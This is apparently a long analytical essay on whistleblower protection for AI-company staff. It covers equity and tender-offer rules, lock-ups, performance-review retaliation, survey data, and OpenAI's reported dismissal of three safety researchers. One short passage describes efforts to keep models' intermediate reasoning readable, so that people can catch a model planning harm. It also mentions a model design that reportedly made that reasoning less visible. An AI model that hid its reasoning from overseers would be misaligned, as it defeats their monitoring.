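In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the company had made employees waive their right to SEC whistleblower awards and get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to inspect the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblowing policy protected disclosures that the law allowed, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

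An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. The fine was less than Ruth's shares earn her in a month. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not stop an employer from using equity to punish an employee for an internal report about a biological-weapons test.

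### Anthropic's severance agreements

The OpenAI story led people to ask whether other developers had similar agreements. In early July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said it had begun removing them on 1 June because it had decided they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against a person who raised safety concerns.

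Anthropic had therefore avoided OpenAI's worst practice, since an employee who refused to sign lost only the severance. But companies mostly offer severance to people they have asked to leave, so these terms would mainly have affected people who might have had a complaint about their dismissal. McCandlish's assurance about enforcement covered safety concerns, and a former employee who wanted to describe how a manager had treated her might have wondered whether that counted as one.

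### Who may sell at a tender offer

In May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, but former employees also need to be able to sell it. OpenAI had warned in its exit papers that anyone who did not sign would be shut out of future tender offers, according to a CNBC story reprinted by Newsio as *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Participants also had to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI". The company could therefore leave someone with shares worth millions of dollars and no practical way to sell them.

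OpenAI also limited former employees to selling $2 million each in at least two tender offers, compared with $10 million for current employees, and former employees usually had to wait months longer. It put those who had joined a competitor in a third group. OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's equity at "fair market value" at any time. This worried people who had told the tax authorities that the fair market value of their units was $0 when they received them. OpenAI replied that it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing.

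A spokesperson also said that OpenAI had offered all eligible staff a chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. That is hard to reconcile with the warning in the exit papers, unless OpenAI had never acted on the warning or considered people who refused to sign ineligible. One former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude anyone from a tender offer, and in what circumstances, but he had received no answer when CNBC published its story.

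Later that month OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let former staff at competitors take part on the same terms as other leavers, and promised not to carry out the forced buybacks. Current staff kept one advantage, which is priority when holders offer more shares than the buyers want. A second CNBC story, reprinted by Newsio (2024), describes these changes but mentions no new rule for people dismissed for cause.

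The priority for current staff could significantly affect how much stock Ruth can sell. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, described a sale in December 2024 in which SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock. Current employees could sell up to $10 million each, but OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. If Ruth had been a former employee with $4.5 million in eligible shares, OpenAI would have guaranteed her the sale of less than half of them.

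She could not have sold any at month 18, even while employed, because sellers could offer only shares that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier. If the company dismissed her then, she would pass the two-year mark six months later, with a former employee's lower priority. She might have bills to pay before then. Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that staff at private companies can owe tax on their shares before they have any chance to sell them.

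OpenAI's later sales were much larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August 2025 that current and former staff planned to sell to a group that included Thrive Capital and Dragoneer. The sale took place in October, still under the two-year rule, and had grown to about $6.6 billion. More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached a new limit of $30 million each, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*. Those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion, or a third of the total.

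In August 2026, OpenAI offered to buy about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* (Feedbagel) reports that the company has also let former staff donate shares to charity, which it had once restricted to current employees. In practice, people who leave OpenAI are no longer excluded from these sales and donations. But the company still decides when each sale takes place, and in 2024 it told staff only that it would try to hold one roughly every year.

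Anthropic has held fewer sales. Wilson dates its first buyback to May 2025, after investors valued the company at $58 billion, and another to early 2026, at $350 billion. In the second sale, staff offered fewer shares than buyers wanted because many preferred to keep them, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. They were betting that the price would keep rising. The company's value had grown about sixfold between the two sales, so Anthropic employees also stood to lose much more money if they forfeited unvested shares.

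### Dismissal for cause

Neither company has publicly promised that someone dismissed for cause may take part in a tender offer. OpenAI would probably allow it. The company opened its tender offers to former staff in general, let them sell up to the same limit as current staff, and promised not to cancel vested units, with no stated exceptions. It would be odd to let people who had joined a competitor sell but exclude someone dismissed for breaking a document-handling rule.

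However, the CNBC stories do not show that OpenAI dropped its old requirement that sellers comply with company policies. If that requirement still applies, OpenAI could decide that an employee dismissed for misconduct does not qualify. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling sensitive information, a kind of breach the requirement could cover. They and Ruth would need to see the terms of the next sale, which OpenAI usually shares only with the people it invites.

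This makes the stated reason for a dismissal financially important, even though at-will employment might seem to make it irrelevant. If Ruth's company called her conduct "cause", it might affect what she could do with $4.5 million in shares. She should find out who decides whether there was cause, and whether an arbitrator can review that decision. If the company alone decides, she could be excluded from a share sale long after she had left because of a manager's disputed account of how she handled a document.

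### What changes when the company lists

A listing eventually ends the company's control over who can sell its shares. Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period, typically six months, in which they cannot sell, so that they do not flood the market. According to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, Anthropic had considered a longer lock-up before it settled on releasing the shares in stages.

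Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, although early employees probably hold much more than recent ones.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Anthropic capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If it had divided the allowance in proportion to holdings, a former employee with $4.5 million in vested shares could have sold about $450,000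 worth that day.

The next releases for shareholders are on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. A much larger one follows Anthropic's annual results, and the rest come in stages over the following year. Former employees were grouped with current ones for the first release, a better position than in OpenAI's tender offers, where they came second. EconoTimes mentions other conditions on these sales, so someone dismissed for cause would still need to check the lock-up agreement she signed.

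Employees who have to wait to sell their shares can lose money. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and only days later, on 20 November, closed at $88.30. An employee who could sell just a tenth of her holding at the opening price would have lost about a fifth of the value of the rest. That could happen to any employee, but a dismissed one may need the money sooner.

Insider-trading law could also stop a dismissed employee who reported a serious safety problem from selling her shares. Suppose she knew that her employer, a listed company, had secretly skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. That information might be important enough to affect the share price, and she could then be unable to sell until the problem became public or no longer mattered, even after she had left. She would need advice from a securities lawyer as well as an employment lawyer.

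Overall, though, a listing makes it easier to speak up. Once the lock-up ends, an employee can sell her vested shares without asking the company and live on the money if she is dismissed. Her unvested shares are as much at risk as before. Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OpenAI filed draft listing papers in June 2026, so its staff may eventually be in the same position.

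### Whether the pledges cover shares

Anthropic's ban on hindering "earned benefits" protects vested shares, and it should also protect an employee's access to a tender offer. If the company let her keep the shares but barred her from selling them because she had reported a breach, it would be hindering a benefit she had earned. The argument that the company never owed anyone a chance to sell would better justify cancelling a tender offer altogether than excluding one person because of her report.

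OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers any adverse action taken because of a report, which is broad enough to include exclusion from a sale. But OpenAI's pledge generally does not extend to former employees outside the EU, and a dismissed employee will be a former employee by the time the next sale opens. Ruth could argue that she was an employee when she made the report and that the company is still punishing her for it. An arbitrator might agree, but her argument would rely on a generous reading of a policy that may not bind the company.

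Unvested shares are harder to describe as earned. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take part of his pay in restricted shares, then resigned before they vested. The California Supreme Court held that he had not earned them because he had not stayed as long as the plan required. Ruth's employer would say the same about her 25,000 unvested shares. She could reply that Schachter chose to leave, whereas her employer dismissed her. Courts do not usually let one side rely on an unmet condition if that side wrongly stopped the other from meeting it.

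For unvested shares, though, the meaning of "earned" may matter less than it seems. Both pledges prohibit dismissing someone because of a report, and the dismissal is what causes the loss of unvested shares, so Ruth would not have to prove that the company took separate action against hers. She would still need a remedy that included the shares, and neither pledge specifies one. In Guz's case, the California Supreme Court suggested that an employer might breach its duty of good faith by dismissing an employee to cheat them out of pay, but its example was pay the employee had already earned.

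A claim under one of the whistleblower statutes would give Ruth a better chance. If she won her job back with her original grant and vesting credit for the months she missed, she would lose little. If she received money instead, she would argue that her lost pay included the shares that would have vested. The company could answer that she might have left anyway, or that it could lawfully have dismissed her the following month for another reason. The two sides would also argue about what the shares were worth. A listed company's shares have a market price, but the only price for a private company's shares might be from the last tender offer, which could be a year old.

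Future grants are the least protected. Nobody has promised Ruth a particular grant next year, so she can hardly call it an earned benefit. If her company usually gives engineers at her level another $1 million in shares each year and gives her $400,000 after she reports the missing test, she has lost $600,000 while keeping her job and all the shares she already had. Under OpenAI's pledge she could call the smaller grant an adverse action, and under Anthropic's she might argue that a false accusation of poor performance had caused it. Either way, she would have to show what she would have received if she had said nothing, and the company would rely mainly on her performance rating to dispute that.

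## Performance reviews and how managers treat dissenters

The size of Ruth's next share grant depends heavily on her performance rating, which her manager influences more than anyone else does. If he resented her report about the missing test, he could punish her in the review in several ways and defend each one as ordinary judgment.

### From self-assessment to improvement plan

Most large technology companies review staff once or twice a year, in roughly the same sequence of steps. The employee assesses her own work, colleagues comment on it, her manager proposes a rating, and a group of managers compares the proposed ratings across teams. The company uses the final ratings to set pay, share grants and promotions. Suppose Ruth's review begins four months after her report.

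Ruth has to decide whether to mention the report in her self-assessment. If she leaves it out, she may appear to have produced nothing in the two weeks she spent helping to run the missing test. If she includes it, she reminds her manager of it but also creates a dated record that he knew about it. She also has to rate herself. According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of research by Iris Bohnet, Oliver Hauser and Ariella Kristal, managers who see an employee's self-rating may lean towards it, so if Ruth rates herself modestly to avoid more friction, she may lower her final rating.

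Ruth's manager may also choose which colleagues comment on her performance. Without breaking any rule, he could ask the product lead whose launch slipped by a week, and the product lead might sincerely write that Ruth is hard to work with.

When the manager proposes a rating, he decides which parts of the year's work mattered most. Ruth, an evaluations engineer, found a serious gap in the launch checks but also delivered some evaluations late. He can give the most weight to the lateness and treat the gap as something anyone in her job should have noticed. Criteria such as "impact" and "collaboration" are loose enough to support that judgment or a more favorable one.

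The comparison across teams, often called calibration, is supposed to catch managers who are too harsh or too generous. It could help Ruth if someone asked why two colleagues who were also late got normal ratings. But most people at the meeting know her only through her manager. If the company limits how many people can get each rating and the group has to move somebody down, he can let it be Ruth by not arguing for her, and the record would not show that he stayed silent.

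The rating then affects her pay. If her target bonus is $60,000 and a low rating halves it, she loses $30,000. A delayed promotion can cost her more. If engineers at the next level receive an extra $500,000 in shares each year, a manager who decides she is "not quite ready" and delays her promotion by a year costs her about that much. He can do this without giving her a bad rating, by not nominating her.

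A low rating can also lead to an improvement plan, which gives an employee a few weeks or months to meet set goals and usually warns that she may lose her job if she fails. Her manager will probably write the goals and judge whether she meets them. He could ask for four evaluations in 60 days even though two depend on another team's data. If she failed, the company would have a written history of criticism, support and missed targets. Her report would be at least six months old by then, well outside the 90 days in which California law presumes retaliation.

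### Projects, computing power and model access

A manager can retaliate before the review because he assigns work every week and seldom has to explain his choices. He could move Ruth from launch evaluations to maintaining old test software, or stop inviting her to the meetings where people decide which risks to study.

Ruth, an evaluations engineer, also needs computing power and access to unreleased models, both of which AI developers ration. Teams compete for computing power, so her manager could give her next experiment a low priority. Companies have good security reasons to limit access to unreleased models, and her manager could cite those reasons while removing her access, which would leave her unable to evaluate the newest model.

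These penalties can cause the poor performance that a later review records. Suppose Ruth loses half her computing time in April as retaliation and finishes half as many evaluations by December. A manager who took over in September and has nothing against her might honestly give her a low rating. She would feel most of the effect of the retaliation through that rating.

HR departments may not recognise such changes as retaliation. EVERFI's *New Survey Reveals Many Employers Lack Protections for Whistleblowers* found that only 65% of the organisations surveyed thought changing someone's duties or schedule could be retaliatory, and only 57% thought so about benefits. EVERFI sells workplace training, so it gains from finding that employers know too little. Still, an employee could easily meet an HR adviser who thinks reassigning staff is simply part of a manager's job.

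### Why OpenAI needs its exception, and how a manager could abuse it

Under OpenAI's exception for honest feedback and performance management, staff can't use a report to avoid fair criticism. US discrimination law has the same limit. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces it, tells employees that making a complaint does not allow them to neglect their duties.

If a pledge has no exception, managers might also give overly generous ratings to people who report concerns. Many managers already avoid giving low ratings because upset employees may gossip, slow down or criticise the company online. *Why Leaders Should Let Minor Mistakes Slide* (Forman, 2026) describes research suggesting that this leniency can be rational. A manager who feared a retaliation complaint would have another reason to overlook bad work.

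A manager accused of retaliation also writes most of the evidence about the employee's performance, and can even treat her safety report as a performance issue. OpenAI expects staff to raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way". Ruth's manager could write that she raised the missing test in an alarming tone, a week before launch, and needs to communicate better. Even if he believes this, he would be lowering her rating for the report while calling it feedback on her manner.

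Ruth would have two good replies. OpenAI's definition of good faith depends on whether her belief was reasonable, not on her tone. The policy also counts a pattern of "singling you out for negative treatment" because of a concern as retaliation, and the normal ratings given to colleagues who were also late are evidence that her manager singled her out. If the company rejected these arguments, she might have nowhere else to take them, because AIWI found nothing in the policy about appeals.

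### How serious a penalty must be

Some penalties are too small to count as retaliation in law. California's test for which ones count comes from *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal USA* (2005). Elysa Yanowitz, a regional sales manager, refused an executive's order to dismiss a saleswoman he considered not attractive enough. She alleged that her superiors then asked her staff for complaints about her, criticised her in front of them and sent her unfair written criticism. The California Supreme Court let her claim go ahead, although no single act had cost her the job.

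In Yanowitz v. L'Oreal, the California Supreme Court held that retaliation must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. This includes treatment that is reasonably likely to harm an employee's job performance or chances of promotion, but not slights that only anger or upset them. Judges must consider a series of acts together. Yanowitz sued under discrimination law, but California courts have since used this test for section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 does not say how serious retaliation must be, so a court would probably apply the same test.

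Under the federal test, from *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), an employer's action counts as retaliation if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. Sheila White was a forklift operator at a Tennessee railway yard. After she complained of sexual harassment, the company moved her to dirtier and harder track work at the same pay. It later suspended her for 37 days, then cleared her and repaid the lost wages. The US Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for her and noted that context matters. Leaving an employee out of lunch is usually trivial, for example, but it might not be if the lunch is a weekly training session that helps people advance. Federal courts have also applied this test to Sarbanes-Oxley claims, which Anthropic's staff can now bring.

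A low rating that cut Ruth's share grant should be serious enough under either test. Losing access to the newest model probably would be too, because she needs it for her job. Missing one launch meeting would not count, but missing every launch meeting for six months might, especially if her computing budget also shrank. If her manager threatened an improvement plan and never started one, her claim might be stronger under the federal test, since the threat could frighten people into silence without changing her job. Ruth should therefore keep a dated list of small incidents, without copying company documents into it.

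OpenAI's pledge covers "any adverse action" taken because of a report and sets no minimum level of harm. An employee could complain under the policy about a single missed meeting, even though no court would consider that complaint.

### Studies of managers and staff who challenge them

In 2012, management researcher Ethan Burris tested how managers respond to staff who challenge or defend existing practices. Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies. In the first, which used data on 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, managers who challenged existing practices tended to get worse ratings. In the second, 45 business students and professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job. In the third, undergraduates in 51 four-person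 teams planned supplies for a bookshop chain, and team leaders again gave lower ratings to members who challenged them.

The restaurant study involved real jobs but could not rule out that weaker performers complained more. The second study avoided that problem by varying only what the employee said, but it had few participants, and they had no real employee to manage. Each study makes up for some of the others' weaknesses, and the effect was in the same direction in all of them.

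NC State University's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* describes a larger project on how much power managers give employees who raise concerns, an outcome closer to losing projects. Troy Smith and colleagues surveyed 315 pairs of managers and employees in China three times over six weeks, then ran an experiment with 528 adults in the United States. In both studies, managers gave less power to people who raised concerns because they saw those people as a threat to their leadership. The exception was employees who also helped the manager a great deal, for instance with a heavy workload. Ruth's manager might forgive her report if she had often helped him meet deadlines, but a pledge should also protect people who haven't given that kind of help.

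Most studies, however, find that employees who speak up tend to get better ratings. In *Voice Echoes*, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed 163 articles containing 238 studies of employees who spoke up constructively. They found that speaking up was generally linked to higher ratings from managers, although some managers felt threatened. The difference from Burris's findings probably comes largely from what people said. Many of the studies counted suggestions for improvement, and a manager may be pleased to hear how the team could work faster.

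Ruth has found that someone marked a test complete when its results folder was empty, so she would be pointing out a problem rather than suggesting an idea. In *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine combined earlier studies of both kinds of speaking up. Employees who suggested new ideas tended to have higher job performance, while those who pointed out harmful practices tended to have lower performance. Retaliation by managers could explain the second result, but so could badly run teams, if people in them have more problems to point out and more trouble doing their work.

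Pointing out problems may also be tiring. Nieberle and Fladerer describe two studies that followed employees over time and found that people who pointed out problems became more depleted, while people who suggested ideas became less so. A reporter's work could therefore actually get worse, and a manager could honestly notice it. Her colleagues may not help much. In other studies that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, people who watched a co-worker raise an ethical problem felt tense or worried and did not speak up in support, although they did support co-workers who proposed an ethical improvement.

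How Ruth raises the problem can affect how her manager reacts. Managers feel more threatened when an employee challenges them in public, and they like employees less for going over their heads. They respond better to concerns phrased as questions. So Ruth might do best to ask her manager privately whether another team ran the test, and offer to run it herself. But a spoken question leaves her with little proof that she raised the concern if he is annoyed anyway, and the company's formal channel bypasses him. A short, polite email to him would be a reasonable compromise.

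In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), Burris and two colleagues compared employees' and managers' accounts of how much the employees spoke up. Employees who thought they spoke up more than their managers thought they did received worse ratings, according to Nieberle and Fladerer. For example, an employee may believe she has given her manager five warnings, while her manager remembers only one as a warning and the rest as complaints.

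### How many reporters say they suffered retaliation

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit, ran the largest recent survey, questioning more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. It published results in *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024). Its earlier US results appear in IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) and in ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) and *Stat of the Week* (2022).

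The UK-based Institute of Business Ethics surveyed over 12,000 working adults in 16 countries for its 2024 report. Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace* gives the survey's international figure for retaliation, and Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* gives the British one. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people, from junior staff to board members, in 53 countries and territories (Insurance Journal, 2024), and reported the results in its *Global Integrity Report*.

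| Survey | Group | Share reporting retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| IR Impact, on ECI's US survey published in 2012 | Employees who reported misconduct | 22% |
| ECI, US, 2013 | Employees who reported misconduct | 22% |
| ECI, US, published in 2018 | Employees who reported misconduct | 44% |
| ECI, US, 2020 | Employees who reported misconduct | 82%, after some or all reports |
| ECI, 42 countries, 2022–23 | Reporters whose managers rarely discouraged speaking up | 22% |
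| ECI, 42 countries, 2022–23 | Reporters whose managers often did | 59% |
| Dental Nursing, 16 countries, 2024 | Employees who raised concerns | 46% |
| Portfolio Adviser, UK, 2024 | Employees who raised concerns | 29% |
| EY, 2023–24 | Employees | 16%, suffered or witnessed |

A range from 16% to 82% is too wide to give Ruth a usable estimate. Actual retaliation in the US is unlikely to have almost quadrupled between 2013 and 2020. ECI told Corporate Compliance Insights that retaliation had tended to rise when more people reported misconduct, and that employees might also have become better at recognising retaliation. EY's figure is lower even though it includes retaliation that people only witnessed, perhaps because EY asked employees in general. If about a quarter of the 753 people surveyed in Britain had known of misconduct, as in the survey as a whole, the British figure comes from only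 about 120 people who spoke up.

All these figures are self-reported. Some employees will blame a poor rating they deserved on having raised a concern. Others will never learn that a manager stopped recommending them for promotion, so they won't report it. ECI's comparison of good and bad managers has a further weakness, because the same employees described both their managers and the retaliation. Those who felt punished would probably also describe their managers as hostile to criticism.

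Most of the retaliation people describe falls short of dismissal. In the results published in 2012, people reported snubs and harassment by colleagues, pay cuts, and fears for their jobs. Seniority offers little protection, since four in ten of EY's board members said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting.

Many people who have never reported misconduct expect trouble if they do. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that a third of the more than 1,000 Americans surveyed feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. The law firm represents employees, so it has an interest in the result. But in ECI's global survey, an even larger share, 62%, saw at least one personal risk in reporting.

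### Why internal reporters bring most retaliation cases

AIWI cites research by Kohn and others that found more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. AIWI infers that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure cannot support that conclusion because, like the SEC's 95% figure, it leaves out people who reported a problem and faced no retaliation.

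Suppose 9,200 employees raise concerns with their employer and 800 go straight to a regulator. If 5% of each group suffers retaliation and sues, the internal reporters bring 460 cases and the others bring 40. Internal reporters then account for 92% of the cases, although both groups face the same risk. Even if reporting to a regulator were twice as risky, internal reporters would still bring 85% of the cases. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route, including those who never sued.

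Court cases also miss most of the penalties described here. Few people hire a lawyer over a cancelled project or a slightly smaller grant.

### Evidence from AI developers

AI developers may treat dissent differently than restaurants and banks do, because arguing about risk is part of many employees' jobs. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for its campaign page *AI Companies* and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One anonymous employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using official channels. Another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

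AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to it, so the quotations cannot show how common these fears are. They suggest why a pledge may not persuade anyone to speak up if staff have never read it or are nervous about looking it up.

The Future of Life Institute records public incidents at each developer. In late 2025 it listed no new retaliation cases at Anthropic or OpenAI since that summer. At Google it listed the case of William Huesman, a former director in the cloud business who resigned in 2024 and sued in November 2025. He alleges that his supervisor "undermined, marginalized and ultimately blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor for misconduct, including being drunk at work. His complaint is unproven and does not concern AI safety, but it describes penalties that a manager could impose without dismissing anyone.

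A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a company treats dissenters well. The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek or Z.ai, two Chinese developers that have published no whistleblower policy. Staff there may be content, or they may be unable to complain in public. Journalists seldom hear about low performance ratings at any company, so even an accurate list of public incidents would contain mostly dismissals, resignations and leaks.

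Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI resembles what Burris found about loyalty. Aschenbrenner worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and wrote a memo criticising the company's security. Before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he said, it questioned him about his views on safety and the team's loyalty to the company. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #8* that, if this is true, OpenAI was treating concerns as a threat. This is one former employee's account, but questions about loyalty would do little to show whether his criticism of the company's security was right.

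Evidence also suggests that AI companies tolerate a good deal of dissent. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates within Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to release their strongest models, or even train new ones.

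That many people would probably not have signed the letter if they had expected to lose their jobs. But a manager cannot easily punish hundreds of people at once, and the signers had not accused their managers of anything. Their request was also close to what company leaders were soon saying. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the company's alignment lead quoted it in a public warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The alignment lead was agreeing with the boss, which Burris found managers reward. Ruth would be alone in telling her manager that his team's checklist was wrong, and he might resent that even if he welcomed a debate about the future of AI.

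### The odds behind one low rating

Suppose Ruth gets a low rating after reporting a safety concern. How likely is it that her manager is retaliating? Suppose also that 20% of managers at her company punish people who report concerns. Those managers give people who report concerns a low rating 60% of the time, and other managers do so 10% of the time, for ordinary reasons.

Of 100 people who report concerns, 20 have a manager who retaliates, and 12 of those 20 get a low rating. The other 80 have a fair manager, and 8 of them get a low rating. Ruth's low rating therefore raises the chance that her manager retaliates from 20% to 60%, since 12 of the 20 people with low ratings have such a manager. A normal rating would have lowered the chance to 10%, since 8 of the 80 people with normal ratings have one.

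Some of the low ratings given by managers who retaliate may be deserved. If 10% of the 20 reporters with such managers would have received a low rating anyway, then 2 of the 12 low ratings from these managers were not due to reporting. Reporting would then have caused only 10 of the 20 low ratings overall, or 50%.

These results depend heavily on the starting figures. If only 5% of managers retaliated, one low rating would make retaliation 24% likely. If Ruth's record were so strong that a fair manager would give her a low rating only 3% of the time, the probability of retaliation would rise from the original 60% to 83%. Her past reviews are therefore valuable evidence, and she should know what is in them before she reports anything.

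The example shows why the burden of proof matters so much, although an arbitrator would decide Ruth's case on what her own manager did, not on averages. There is a 60% chance that retaliation contributed to her rating, which makes it more likely than not, so she would pass the first step under section 1102.5. The company would fail the second, because there is only a 50% chance that she would have received the same rating anyway. If Ruth had to prove that she would have had a better rating without the report, she would have an even chance at best.

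An employer can see patterns in performance ratings that a single employee cannot. If it compared the ratings of 100 people who reported concerns with those of similar colleagues, it might find 20 low ratings where it expected about 10. With only ten people, the same rates would produce two low ratings instead of one, which could easily be chance. EVERFI found that only 19% of organisations assign someone to check the performance reviews of people who have reported a concern.

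## When the company gives another reason for the dismissal

An employer that dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern almost never names the concern as its reason. It will say that she missed deadlines, mishandled a document or mistreated a colleague. OpenAI's pledge prohibits adverse action taken "because" an employee raised a concern, so a dispute over a dismissal usually depends on why the company acted. The company holds most of the evidence, including the investigation file, managers' messages to each other and records of how it treated others who broke the same rule. The employee usually loses access to her work email within minutes of being dismissed.

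### Four explanations for the same dismissal

Suppose Ruth reports the missing test and emails a copy of the launch checklist to her personal account as proof. A month later the company dismisses her for sending confidential material outside its systems. She did send it, but that alone does not establish why the company dismissed her.

The company may have dismissed Ruth for a reason unrelated to her report. Perhaps security software flagged the email, the investigators had never heard of the report, and the company had dismissed three other people that year for doing the same thing. Ruth would then have lost her job for breaking a rule, and the company would have kept its pledge.

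The stated reason may instead be a pretext. If nobody at the company cared about the checklist, which contained nothing secret, and her manager wanted her gone, the email was an excuse.

Selective enforcement is harder to recognise, because the rule is real and the employee did break it. A dozen of Ruth's colleagues might forward documents to themselves so they can work at weekends, while the company punishes only the employee who delayed a launch.

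Managers can also have mixed motives. The email might normally have earned Ruth a written warning, but her manager was angry about the launch and dismissed her instead.

OpenAI's pledge clearly prohibits dismissal on a pretext. It should also cover selective enforcement, since it lists singling someone out for raising a concern as retaliation. It is less clear about mixed motives because it doesn't specify how much the concern must have contributed to the decision. California's whistleblower statutes set a standard for this and put most of the burden of proof on the employer.

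A company can also be selective about whom it investigates. Suppose 50 of its 500 researchers have broken a rule against sending documents to personal accounts, and 20 of the 500 have raised safety concerns. If those 20 broke the rule at the same rate as everyone else, about 2 of them have done so. If the company searches only the accounts of the 20, it will find and dismiss those 2 but not the other 48 rule-breakers. Both dismissals would follow a real breach, and the company could truthfully say that it had dismissed everyone it caught. Anyone reviewing the dismissals would have to ask why the company searched only those accounts.

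### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). She had coined the term "pacing", which AI company employees adopted in their open letter that July.

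Balesni was also working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people who read those steps can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful. On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made those steps less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source.

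Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the inquiry. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher then at Redwood Research, which had examined the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. OpenAI reportedly found that chats with him had disappearing messages switched on.

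The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and specifically deny being The Information's source. They had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible, and the article raised the same concern. Their campaign gave the company a sensible reason to consider them when it looked for the source of the leak, but also a possible motive to punish them.

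California generally bars employers from demanding access to an employee's personal messages, but it allows requests for material reasonably believed to be relevant to a misconduct investigation. If Ruth had messaged a lawyer or the Attorney General's office from her phone, an employer searching it for evidence of a leak might also learn about a report that the law protects.

Each of the three described a different explanation from OpenAI:

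| Researcher | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as its reason | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and the company no longer trusted him | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked |

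Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him this in a meeting, with no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Turner, Scorah and Koch, Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. If she is right, it is odd that OpenAI treated the incident as grounds for dismissal, because a company that punishes people for reporting their own mistakes will hear about fewer of them. But her account covers only one incident, and OpenAI alleges others.

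### What OpenAI has said and what remains unpublished

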